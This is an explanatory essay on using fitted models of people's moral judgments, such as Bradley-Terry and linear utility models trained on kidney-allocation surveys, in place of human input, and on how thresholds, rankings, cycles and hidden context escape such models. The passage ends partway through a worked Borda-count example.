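# The limits of using modelled human moral judgments in place of human input to AI decisions

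## How moral judgments are collected and turned into a model

Computers already help decide matters of moral weight, such as which patient receives a donated organ. One way to build moral priorities into such a system is to have it predict what people would judge right. Researchers ask volunteers about made-up cases, fit a mathematical model to their answers, and apply the model to cases nobody has answered. The first step, asking people to judge or choose between cases to learn their moral priorities, is called moral preference elicitation. If a system acts on the model's prediction instead of asking anyone, the prediction stands in for human input. Human input here means a judgment that a person gives on the actual case or policy, knowing that it will count.

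The most detailed studies of stand-ins concern the allocation of donated kidneys. Far more people need a transplant than there are donors. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) puts the number waiting in the United States at roughly 100,000. In the simplest case, one kidney could go to either of two medically suitable patients. One may expect more years of life from the transplant, while the other has waited longer or has a child at home. Doctors can estimate the years, but someone must make a moral judgment about how many of them a child at home should outweigh, and must do so before the organ stops being viable.

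### Reasons for predicting instead of asking

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a donor had died and that he had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the organ. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Fatigue would not affect a model fitted to hundreds of choices he had made in calmer conditions, and the model would give the same answer to the same case every time.

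Other reasons concern the speed, number and complexity of decisions. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out that some decisions come too fast for a person, as when a self-driving car is about to hit someone, and that others, such as which advertisement to show, are each too small to bother anyone with but add up. Some moral choices are also part of a computation that no human could do by hand. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), who interviewed twenty people about kidney decisions, add that, according to advocates, a model can also reflect the values of the particular person it serves.

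Removing bias takes more work than removing fatigue, because a model fitted to biased answers will reproduce the bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial, which may differ from what they do judge. They propose to leave facts such as race out of the cases, give some respondents more information than others, and measure how much the answers change. They had not tested all of these corrections when they wrote.

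People use such models in three ways. The first is to predict one person's judgments, such as the surgeon's, as a second opinion. If the prediction differs from his own judgment, he has a reason to reconsider, but he still decides. The second is to summarise a group's judgments, so that a hospital or a policymaker can see what the public or the staff would favour. The third is to replace consultation, so that the prediction settles the case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg defend the first two uses and say that they would not hand decisions over completely in the foreseeable future. Errors matter most in the third use, because no human judgment follows that could catch them.

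### From survey answers to a score

Researchers first choose the features, which are the facts about each option that the model will take into account. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask members of the public which facts about a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then merge duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new respondents about the edited list. In their preliminary surveys, nearly everyone accepted urgency, waiting time and likelihood of success, and the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. Respondents disagreed about criminal record and number of dependents.

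Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that people seem better at naming relevant features than at weighing them, so researchers infer each feature's weight from respondents' choices instead of asking for it directly. They build scenarios in which the features conflict and present them as pairwise comparisons. For example, respondents see two patients and choose which should get the kidney.

Asking about every pair of patients becomes impractical as features are added. Three features with two values each give eight possible patients and 28 pairs, which a volunteer can judge in one sitting. Ten such features give 1,024 possible patients and more than half a million pairs. Researchers therefore ask about a small share of the pairs and use a formula to predict the answers for the rest.

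The usual formula is the linear utility model. It scores each option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the value of a feature, such as years on the waiting list, and each w is the weight that the model gives it. People do not choose the higher-scoring option every time, so a second formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option is chosen:

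P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(A) − U(B)]))

With equal scores the probability is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead.

In an invented example, a person's answers yield weights of 0.10 per life-year gained, 0.5 per dependent and 0.2 per year waited.

| | Life-years gained | Dependents | Years waited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |
| Patient B | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 |

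The difference is −0.3, and 1 / (1 + exp(0.3)) is about 0.43, so the model predicts that this person would choose A about 43% of the time and B about 57%.

The weights also determine how the factors trade off against each other. For this imaginary person, one dependent counts for as much as five life-years, or two and a half years of waiting. The overall size of the weights represents how reliably the person follows their priorities, with small weights meaning that their answers look closer to chance. If all three weights are doubled, B still comes out ahead by the same proportions, but the probability for A drops to 0.35.

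Researchers estimate the weights from people's recorded choices. A computer searches for the weights that would make those choices most probable. The researchers leave some of the choices out of this search, then check whether the fitted model predicts them.

If the system is to serve more than one person, researchers have to combine people's judgments. They can pool all the answers and fit a single model, in which case the probability describes a respondent picked at random, or they can fit a model to each person and count each model's choice as a vote. For new patients, the system computes the scores and, in the simplest arrangement, gives the kidney to whoever scores higher, so the 57 per cent in the example becomes a definite decision for B.

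### Two early demonstrations

The best-known collection of moral choices for machines is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. According to Keswani and colleagues, participants saw an autonomous vehicle that had to harm either its passengers or pedestrians, and said which outcome they preferred. The experimenters varied who the people were and what action the car would have to take, to find out which factors affected the answers. Other researchers later used the data to train models that predict the judgments of individuals and groups, and these predictions could be used in place of human input.

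Freedman and colleagues extended the method to an allocation algorithm for kidney exchanges. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney does not match. Two such pairs can swap donors, and cycles of three or four pairs are also possible. Exchanges use algorithms because finding the set of swaps that helps the most patients is a hard computational problem. Many exchanges also give some transplants extra weight. Freedman and colleagues say a committee sets these weights, often in an opaque and ad hoc way. Their survey would replace or inform that committee.

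Respondents joined through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. A first group of 100 each named four facts about patients that an allocation policy ought to consider and four that it ought not. Age was the fact most often named for consideration, with 80 mentions, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health behaviour such as drinking followed with 53, and general health with 44. Dependents got only 18 mentions and were left out of the rest of the study. A second group of 289 then compared pairs of patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or a skin cancer in remission. Each respondent judged all 28 pairs, for 8,092 comparisons in total across the group, and took seven minutes on average.

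Pooling the answers in a Bradley-Terry model gave each of the eight kinds of patient a weight, with the favourite fixed at 1:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | past cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | past cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | past cancer | 0.024 |
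| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | past cancer | 0.003 |

These weights are the exponentials of utility scores like those in the worked example, so the chance that a respondent chooses one patient over another is the first patient's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. For the top two rows, that is 1 / 1.236, or about 81 per cent. The weights reflect how consistently respondents preferred one patient to another. As Freedman and colleagues point out, this does not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

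The team also fitted a linear version, with one coefficient per feature. The published table appears to match its scores to the wrong row labels, since they fit an additive model only when read in order of profile number. On that reading, being 70 multiplies a patient's weight by about 0.09, frequent drinking by 0.13 and the past cancer by 0.29, and the eight patients rank in the same order as in the table above.

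The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring who the patients were, and then used the weights only to choose among solutions of that size. It always ranked a solution that saved three patients above one that saved two, whatever the patients' ages. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

They ran the standard and the weighted algorithm on simulated patients, twenty runs of five simulated years each. Both matched about 61.7 per cent of the pairs overall. The standard algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, whereas the weighted one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, because easy pairs were matched either way. When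 the team replaced the weights with numbers between 0.993 and 1 in the same order, the results barely changed. For a tie-breaker, then, the survey only needed to produce the right ranking, but that ranking alone considerably changed which hard-to-match patients received a kidney.

### How close this is to real use

Freedman and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and advise against using its weights on real patients. For real use, they would want doctors, patients, donors and policymakers to be involved, age to have more than two values, and experts to advise respondents on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's assistant for surgeons is a research proposal, and the models trained on Moral Machine data are also research.

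Actual organ policy has come closest to this in an exercise run by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which maintains the US registry and writes the allocation rules. The OPTN has been moving towards "continuous distribution". The older rules sort candidates into classes, and nobody in a lower class can come before anyone in a higher one. Under continuous distribution, each candidate gets points for several attributes, and the weighted sum of those points decides the order of offers. This is much like the linear utility model, so somebody has to set the weights.

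In early 2022 the network invited people to compare eight kidney attributes in pairs and rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 9. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that the 431 participants ranked medical urgency first and placement efficiency, meaning a short trip for the organ, last. Larkin warns that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". It was open on the network's website, but 65 per cent of participants were transplant hospital professionals, 10 per cent were patients, and 1 per cent were "general public/other".

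Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, explain that the committees used the weights derived from the answers as a baseline for choosing which policies to simulate, not as the final policy. Later design work relied more on computation. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator that cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds, which let the kidney committee search thousands of possible policies.

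OPTN (2025) lists kidney continuous distribution as "paused", following a federal directive that took effect on 1 July 2025. The directive halted all new work of this kind until the network had dealt with organs going to patients out of the official order. This practice had grown fast, and Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, counts 4,595 such kidneys in 2024. The network was still working on the problem when OPTN (2026) summarised its April board meeting, so the condition for lifting the pause had not yet been met.

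For lungs, by contrast, continuous distribution has been in force since 2023, and the lung committee had used the same kind of ranking exercise. But the board can still change the weights. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the board responded to the out-of-sequence problem in November 2025 with an emergency action that raised placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent of the score and reduced everything else in proportion. Participants in all three of the network's exercises, for lungs, kidneys and pancreases, had given placement efficiency the least emphasis. In public comments up to July 2026, respondents objected that the board had overridden the lung committee's unanimous advice.

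The lung score is therefore not a substitute for human input, because it doesn't predict anyone's judgment. The people who took part in the exercises gave human input on a policy, and officials could weigh and overrule that input. The score shows that a national allocation system can run on a weighted sum of moral priorities, but it doesn't show whether a prediction could supply those priorities.

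### What the method takes for granted

A stand-in built this way depends on several assumptions. It assumes that life-years, dependents and waiting time are all the person would want to know before choosing, because the model can't take into account a fourth fact that would change the answer. It also assumes that the person has a view about the invented patients A and B, because the survey records a guess and a conviction in the same way. Finally, it assumes that this view will last from the survey until a kidney arrives, which may be years later.

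The formula must also fit how people judge. In the linear model, a dependent adds 0.5 whoever the patient is, and the twentieth life-year adds as much as the first. According to Keswani and colleagues, the standard assumption in this field is that people have stable preferences, often ordered by a linear utility function. Finally, when the model represents a hospital or a country, it must be possible to combine many people's views. If one respondent puts the child at home first and another counts only life-years, the combined answer must be one that can fairly pass for the judgment of both.

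## How people decide, and what the usual models leave out

A pairwise comparison records which patient a person chose, but not how they chose. The linear utility model assumes that they weighed every feature and added up the results. Keswani and colleagues examined this assumption by having their twenty interviewees reason aloud, to learn how people get from the facts about two patients to a judgment between them.

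### Twenty interviews

The team recruited members of the US public between January and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were between 19 and 53 years old, 13 were women, and on average they placed themselves well to the liberal side on social questions. The interviewer explained that patients live for five to ten years on average on dialysis, the regular treatment that does the work of a healthy kidney. Participants then imagined that they had joined a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys.

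The interviewer first asked which facts about a patient should and should not count, then went through a prepared list that included age, obesity and criminal record. Participants then made three pairwise comparisons. For the first, a short computer script set two features that the participant had just called relevant against each other, with everything else equal. For example, one patient might have three dependents and one year on the waiting list, and the other no dependents and seven years. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and described each patient by six features. The team expected these to be hard because they came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. Participants disagreed on both, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

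Participants then rated how well five descriptions matched the way they had decided:

- going with their gut
- choosing the option they would regret least
- choosing the option that gave them most satisfaction or pride
- stringing together if-then statements with cut-offs
- giving each feature a weight and adding up or comparing the weights

Finally, the interviewer asked participants what they thought of using AI for such decisions. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the whole team discussed the codes and grouped them into themes, a method called reflexive thematic analysis.

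Participants disagreed about which features matter, and those who agreed on a feature often had different reasons for it. Some counted years on the waiting list because they showed urgency, some because they showed how long the patient had suffered, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. Someone who cares about the queue can count every year equally, but several of those who cared about suffering counted the wait only once it reached the five-to-ten-year range. They had learned that range from the interviewer a few minutes earlier, so a different briefing might have produced a different cut-off. In all, 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or some other non-linear transformation of a feature. Some participants saw past drinking as evidence of how well the patient would look after a new kidney, and others saw it as a matter of blame. These two groups would probably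 disagree about a patient who had since stopped drinking.

Participants also combined the features in different ways, and sometimes the same person's approach changed from one comparison to the next. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then relied on it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their answer.

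Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful, while 17 urged caution and wanted substantial human oversight, so at least ten held both views. Those in favour mentioned sorting patients by agreed criteria, freedom from human bias, and relief from guilt. Participants' worries included errors, bias against marginalised groups and a loss of empathy, and several wanted a human to make the final decision. One participant objected that AI systems "don't have my thought process."

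Interviews with twenty people cannot show how common any of this is in the population, and these twenty leaned liberal and were comfortable enough online to join a video call with a researcher. Each participant also considered only three comparisons, which is too few to fit a model to anyone's judgments. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have left out considerations that influenced them and might reason differently if a real kidney were at stake. The interviews are better evidence of variety in how people decide, because they show that people who have time to think sometimes describe processes that the linear model cannot represent.

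### Thresholds, rankings and points

Seven participants ignored differences they considered small, which breaks the assumption of additivity. In one comparison, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, who had waited two years longer. One participant said that two years was a small difference and decided on life-years alone. In a linear model with a weight of 0.2 per year of waiting, those two years always add 0.4 to B's score, which is enough to change the result in a close case. The model also adds small advantages together, so a patient who is slightly ahead on three features can win because of all three, even if a person who ignores each small difference would see no advantage.

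Three participants treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter. One of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent, and did not want to weigh the two cases against each other. In a linear model, the second child adds as much as the first. Some published models use only the difference between the two patients, such as "one more dependent", so they cannot distinguish a choice between patients with no dependents and one from a choice between patients with one and two. For this participant, having one dependent rather than none could decide the case, but having two rather than one counted for nothing. A model of their choices needs each patient's actual number of dependents as well as the difference.

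Other participants ranked the features. One put life-years first and considered dependents only if the patients were close on life-years. A linear model can represent a plain ranking by giving life-years a large enough weight to override everything else, but it cannot represent this participant's rule, which makes dependents irrelevant when the gap in life-years is wide and decisive when it is narrow. Some participants applied their rankings less strictly. One valued time on the waiting list but would still put a newcomer with one year to live ahead of somebody who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

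For some participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said that dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young, which they took as a sign that the dependents were young too. The linear model assumes that a feature has the same weight whatever the values of the others. Another participant's weight for waiting time depended on who the other patient was, and was higher in the third comparison than in the second because the patients in the third were closer on everything else.

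Four participants counted points. One gave patient A three points, for dependents, life-years and a normal weight, and patient B two, for working hours and time waited, then said that dependents and life-years should count for more. Counting points comes closest to the linear model, since both involve addition. But in a simple count, a patient who is ahead on life-years gets one point whether the lead is one year or fifteen.

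The ratings of the five strategies are the best evidence in the study for the linear model. Most participants said that assigning weights matched their own process best, and if-then statements came second. When the interviewer asked about the weights, participants could say which features counted for more but could not give numbers. Several also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, so Keswani and colleagues put more trust in the reasons people gave during the comparisons. The ratings are still some evidence for the linear model, because a person can weigh things consistently without knowing the weights. But they are also compatible with thresholds, since a person may discard small differences first and then weigh what is left.

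Researchers can fix some of these failures within the same basic design by recording dependents as yes or no, or by adding a combined feature for young patients with dependents. But the model still gives each patient a single score, so it can't capture habits that depend on the difference between two particular patients.

### A rule that no score can reproduce

Suppose a person follows a simple rule when two patients compete for a kidney. If one patient would gain over five years of life more than the other, that patient gets the kidney. Otherwise it goes to whoever has waited longer. The rule is invented, but it combines two things that participants described, namely ignoring small differences and moving down a ranking of features. Now consider three patients:

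| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 1 |
| Y | 16 | 3 |
| Z | 12 | 5 |

X and Y are four life-years apart, so the person chooses Y, who has waited longer. Y and Z are also four apart, so the person chooses Z, who has waited longer than Y. But X and Z are eight apart, so the person decides by life-years and chooses X, which makes the three choices a cycle.

No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce these three choices. Y's score would have to be higher than X's, and Z's higher than Y's. That would make Z's score higher than X's, but the person chose X over Z. Making the score nonlinear, whether by adding curves or interactions or by using a neural network, would not help. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which is about modelling which chatbot answers people prefer, makes the same point about the Bradley-Terry model.

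A researcher could still fit a Bradley-Terry model to this person's choices. If the data contained each of the three pairs equally often, the best fit would give all three patients the same score, and so a 50 per cent chance of being chosen in any pair. That is also the model expected for someone who decided by tossing a coin, although this person followed a definite rule each time.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for this kind of failure. The test uses the log-odds for each pair of options, which is the logarithm of the probability of choosing one divided by the probability of choosing the other. An exact Bradley-Terry score exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of options. If the person in the example follows the rule nine times out of ten, each step around the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X has log-odds of about 2.2. The total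 is about 6.6, so no exact score exists. The paper shows that data from people who attend to different features in different comparisons generally fails the test.

Some statistical models do allow for loops. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits the comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a part that goes in circles, so a researcher can see how much the scores leave out. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) scores pairs of options instead of single options, so it can represent a loop. But a hospital needs to know which patient comes first, and it can't get that from a loop, however accurately the loop is modelled. If X, Y and Z all need the same kidney and a person's preferences among them form a loop, that person would have preferred a different recipient whichever patient gets it.

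Reversing any one of the three choices would remove the loop, but each reversal puts a different patient first, and the recorded choices give no reason to reverse one rather than another. The person might agree, on seeing all three patients side by side, that the loop is a mistake. Even if it is, and a good stand-in should remove it, somebody would have to ask the person which choice to reverse.

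### Rules, black boxes and cognitively faithful models

Many participants justified their choices with if-then rules, so the model could instead be a set of such rules. Rules can express cut-offs, and people can read them. But Keswani and colleagues point out that covering every possible combination of patients might take an infeasibly large number of rules. They add that the rules would have to be personal, because people differ in their cut-offs, in how they simplify each feature, and in which rules they use at all. They suggest that the model apply a person's own rules first, then use a linear score if those rules don't produce a decision.

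Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and neural networks can learn thresholds and interactions from data without anyone specifying them. The usual objection is that nobody can read the resulting process. Some methods explain a model's outputs after the fact, but the explanation may not describe how the model produced them, and people may not understand it. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a finding by Siu and colleagues that researchers have evaluated under 1 per cent of explanation methods for human understanding.

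Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to keep the flexibility without the opacity. They built models in two stages that follow how psychologists think people simplify a choice. In the first stage, an "editing rule" turns each feature into a number of points. The rule can be a straight line, as in the linear model, but it can also be a step that treats one dependent and two alike, or a curve that flattens out as life-years increase. In the second stage, the model adds up the points and compares the two patients:

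U = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

Each h is the editing rule for one feature, and the computer learns this rule from the person's choices. If every h multiplies its feature by a weight, the formula reduces to the linear utility model. The team also let one feature serve as context, so that the rule for life-years, for example, could differ between patients with and without dependents. It required each rule to run in one direction within a given context, so that an extra life-year could not help one patient and hurt another.

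The form of the model follows from four axioms about choice. The first is that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference. The second is that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C. The third, which is more technical, is that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some possible pair. The fourth is that the effects of changing each of two features alone determine the effect of changing both, except where one of them is the context.

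To test the models, Cousins and colleagues used kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected for a study of whether people's answers stay the same. The choices came from two groups, one of 15 people with about 383 usable answers each and one of 40 people with about 330 each. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person using 70 per cent of that person's answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this twenty times with different splits. They also created five artificial decision-makers who followed rules taken from the interviews. The table shows the average percentage of choices that the main types of model predicted correctly.

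| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Artificial decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility model | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Cognitively faithful model | 90 | 90 | 89 |

With real people, the linear model did as well as any other model. The cognitively faithful model led by one point in the larger group, but the standard deviations were around five points, so that lead means little. The opaque models, the neural network and the random forest, were no more accurate than the linear model in either group, perhaps because a few hundred answers per person are not enough for them.

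The cognitively faithful models did reveal more about individuals. For one of the 15 people, such a model predicted 78 per cent of choices correctly, against 76 for the linear model and 70 for the decision tree. It also showed that the first dependent counted for far more than the second, and that extra years of life counted only when the patient had no dependents. The linear model showed that dependents and drinking mattered most to this person and past crimes hardly at all, but it could not show either of those patterns. However, Cousins and colleagues inferred the patterns from the person's choices, and they say user studies are still needed to establish whether people understand and trust such models.

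The artificial decision-makers allow a stricter check, because their rules are known. One of them gave a point to any patient who had waited for over six years, and the fitted model showed a jump at that value. The new models beat both the linear model and the neural network for four of the five artificial decision-makers. The exception was one that counted how many features favoured each patient. Counting can produce loops, as the five-year rule does. With three features, X can lead Y on two, Y can lead Z on two, and Z can lead X on two. This may be why a model with one score per patient did not do better for that decision-maker.

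Cousins and colleagues' theorem shows that their first three axioms together imply one score for each patient, although they describe the axioms as weaker than the assumption that people have a single underlying utility. Their models can therefore represent a threshold on a patient's own value, such as six years of waiting, but not a threshold on the gap between two patients. The seven interviewees who ignored small differences were using a threshold on the gap. Cousins and colleagues accept that real choices sometimes violate the axioms. They present the models as a description of how people would ideally decide, and leave open whether a system should follow people's ideal process or their actual one.

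The five-year rule also helps explain how a linear model can be wrong about the process and still predict most choices correctly. Suppose life-years gained vary evenly between 0 and 20, waiting times vary evenly between 0 and 10 years, and a researcher draws pairs of patients at random. The best linear weights then reproduce the rule-follower's choice in about 90 per cent of pairs. In half of the pairs one patient is ahead on both features, and any positive weights give the right answer. All the errors come from the other half, where the features conflict and the model is wrong about one time in five. In the interviews, too, people decided quickly when everything they cared about favoured the same patient, and their processes differed when it did not. Average accuracy over random pairs combines these easy cases with the hard ones, which are the only ones where people would want a second opinion.

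### Does the process have to match?

These accuracy figures support the reply that only correct predictions matter. If the computer gives the kidney to the patient the surgeon would have chosen, neither patient is better or worse off because the computer reached that choice differently. In their position paper, Keswani and colleagues quote a version of this view, that trust in AI "should be primarily based on its objective performance". A hospital that accepts this view should use the linear model, which is simple, readable and as accurate as the other models.

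The reply works as long as the system handles only the kinds of cases researchers tested it on. In the kidney data, no patient had more than two dependents. Suppose a linear model fitted to such data gives 0.5 points per dependent and 0.1 per life-year, so that one dependent is worth five years of life. A patient with five dependents would then get an advantage worth 25 years. A model of someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents would still give an advantage worth about five. The survey's cases may not be enough to tell the two models apart, so choosing between their predictions for this patient requires some knowledge of how the person decides.

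When a model stands in for a person choosing between patients, nobody records what the person would have judged, so the model's errors can go unnoticed. Cousins and colleagues argue that in areas without a "ground truth", such as kidney allocation, users have to understand the model's process in order to validate it. This is a good argument for models that people can read, but a weaker one for models that reason like people, because a linear model is easy to read and may be nothing like the user's own thinking. A closer match does help with one part of validation, because people who see their own rule written down can confirm or correct it, whereas few could say whether a weight of 0.1 per life-year is right.

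A model can also copy people too closely. Some of the shortcuts in the interviews expressed a moral view, as when a participant refused to weigh the suffering of one child against that of two. Others look more like ways to get through a difficult question. One participant described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" before settling on life-years. A computer doesn't need to save effort this way, and the participant might not want it to imitate that shortcut.

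Choices alone often cannot show which kind of shortcut a person used. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that, without further restrictions, many different combinations of what people value, what they pay attention to and what they do by default produce exactly the same choices. For example, a person who considers the second child irrelevant would make the same choices as a person who never looked at that line of the table. Predicting their choices more accurately would not distinguish them, but asking about their reasons might.

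In the position paper, Keswani and colleagues propose that researchers ask people for such reasons along with their choices, and let them inspect and correct the fitted model. If the reasons and the choices conflict, the person would decide whether to change the model or the judgment. Keswani and colleagues accept that people's accounts of their own reasoning are sometimes wrong, so they suggest checking them against other evidence, such as which facts a person looks at first and whether their choices change when a supposedly important feature changes.

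### Do people want a system that reasons as they do?

The evidence is mixed on whether users care if an AI reasons as people do. For the position paper, the team asked 150 people in the United States to compare three imaginary kinds of AI, all equally accurate. The first could not explain its decisions, the second explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third explained them accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". About 87 per cent could imagine situations in which they would prefer the third. A clear majority preferred it for five of 16 specific uses, including medical allocation, bail and advice on moral dilemmas. In questions about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, most people rated accuracy as essential. Over a quarter also rated it essential that the system decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter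 called this very desirable.

The wording probably helped the human-like system, because its description included the compliments "thoughtful" and "informed", while its main rival's included the word "foreign". A thoughtful, informed person may also reason differently from the respondent, so the comparison of the three systems does not show that people want their own process copied. Because the survey stipulated equal accuracy, it does not measure how much accuracy people would give up for a better match.

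In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on the decision separately from agreement on the reasons. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work, each with responses from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that the participant's values seemed to favour and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the third 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent.

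People who want advice may value familiar reasons more than a recommendation they agree with. But the researchers inferred participants' favoured option from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would do, so some participants may have preferred the adviser with the "opposite" recommendation because they agreed with it.

The preference also disappeared when participants chose among the same advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. The fully matching adviser gained about 13 percentage points relative to the one that shared only the participants' reasons, and no adviser had a reliable lead. Participants turned down all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about which to consult, and in 38 per cent of choices about which to let act for them. A stand-in that replaces consultation resembles an adviser that acts for someone, and in that role sharing a participant's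 reasons gave an adviser no detectable advantage.

How closely a model needs to match a person's judgment may depend on how the two differ. The position paper describes research by Borders and colleagues on military medics, who have to decide how much danger to accept in reaching a casualty. Medics were willing to leave such decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured casualties from their own side. This suggests that a surgeon deciding who gets a kidney might tolerate a model that gives a year of waiting somewhat more or less weight than the surgeon would, but reject one that considers something the surgeon thinks should never count.

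## Judgments made with incomplete information

A model fitted to survey answers can use only the facts that the survey recorded, but respondents may have had others in mind. "One dependent" could be a toddler, a student or an elderly parent, and a patient's obesity could come from diet, medication or illness. Respondents are not told which but have to choose anyway, so they guess. Two interviewees in the kidney study openly inferred the dependents' age from the patient's, and some interviewees said that more facts might change their judgment.

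The researchers who write such surveys know that their features are vague. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask which kinds of crime should count in their own list, whether past drinking matters only if it caused the kidney disease, and whether age matters in itself or only as a sign of life expectancy. They plan experiments that vary age and life expectancy separately, but they accept that no feasible set of experiments could settle every such question. Different people therefore interpret the same description differently. One person may also interpret it differently at different times, picturing a toddler one day and a grown son another.

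### A hundred judges and one dependent

Suppose that patient A would gain 8 years of life from a kidney and has one dependent, while patient B would gain 12 years and has none. Of a hundred people asked who should get the kidney, sixty picture the dependent as a small child and choose A, and forty picture an adult and choose B. Suppose also that they have no moral disagreement, so all hundred would choose A if they knew the dependent was a small child and B if they knew it was an adult.

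The survey records only the choices, so the model learns that a respondent has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. If a real pair of patients has the same recorded features and A's dependent is an adult, the system gives the kidney to A, although all hundred judges would have given it to B. If the dependent is a small child, the system makes the right choice but wrongly implies that forty of the judges would object.

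The usual test of accuracy compares the model's predictions with answers that were not used to fit it. This would not reveal the problem, because the people who gave those answers were guessing too. About 60 per cent of those answers would favour A, as the model predicts.

The split is also ambiguous. It could come from sixty people who think that any dependent should count for a lot and forty who think otherwise, which would be a real moral disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers to forced choices cannot separate lasting differences between people from momentary variation, or from answers given by people who had no preference but had to choose. They show that a survey can measure how many people have no preference by letting them abstain, and how much of the disagreement lasts by asking the same person again. In the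 example, two judges picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time. A judge's own two answers will also differ 48 per cent of the time if he pictures the dependent afresh each time, with the same odds, but will never differ if he always pictures the same dependent.

But neither addition would separate a lasting difference in assumptions from a lasting difference in values. A judge who always pictures a toddler gives the same answers as one who thinks dependents of any age matter enormously. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to state the dependent's age or ask the judges what they pictured.

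### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data the model learns from. This includes facts that only the judge could see, differences between judges or in the criteria they applied, and lapses in their reasoning. The paper is about training chatbots on people's choices between two responses, but its definition is general enough to include the age that a judge imagines for a dependent.

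Their main result is that the Bradley-Terry model, when fitted to such data, ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule. In this setting, an option's Borda count is the average share of people who choose it over each of the other options.

If the hundred judges were also asked about a patient C, who has no dependents and would gain 10 years, the sixty who picture a small child would rank the patients A, B, C. The forty who picture an adult would rank them B, C, A.

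| Patient | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 years, one dependent) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B (12 years, no dependents) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C (10 years, no dependents) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

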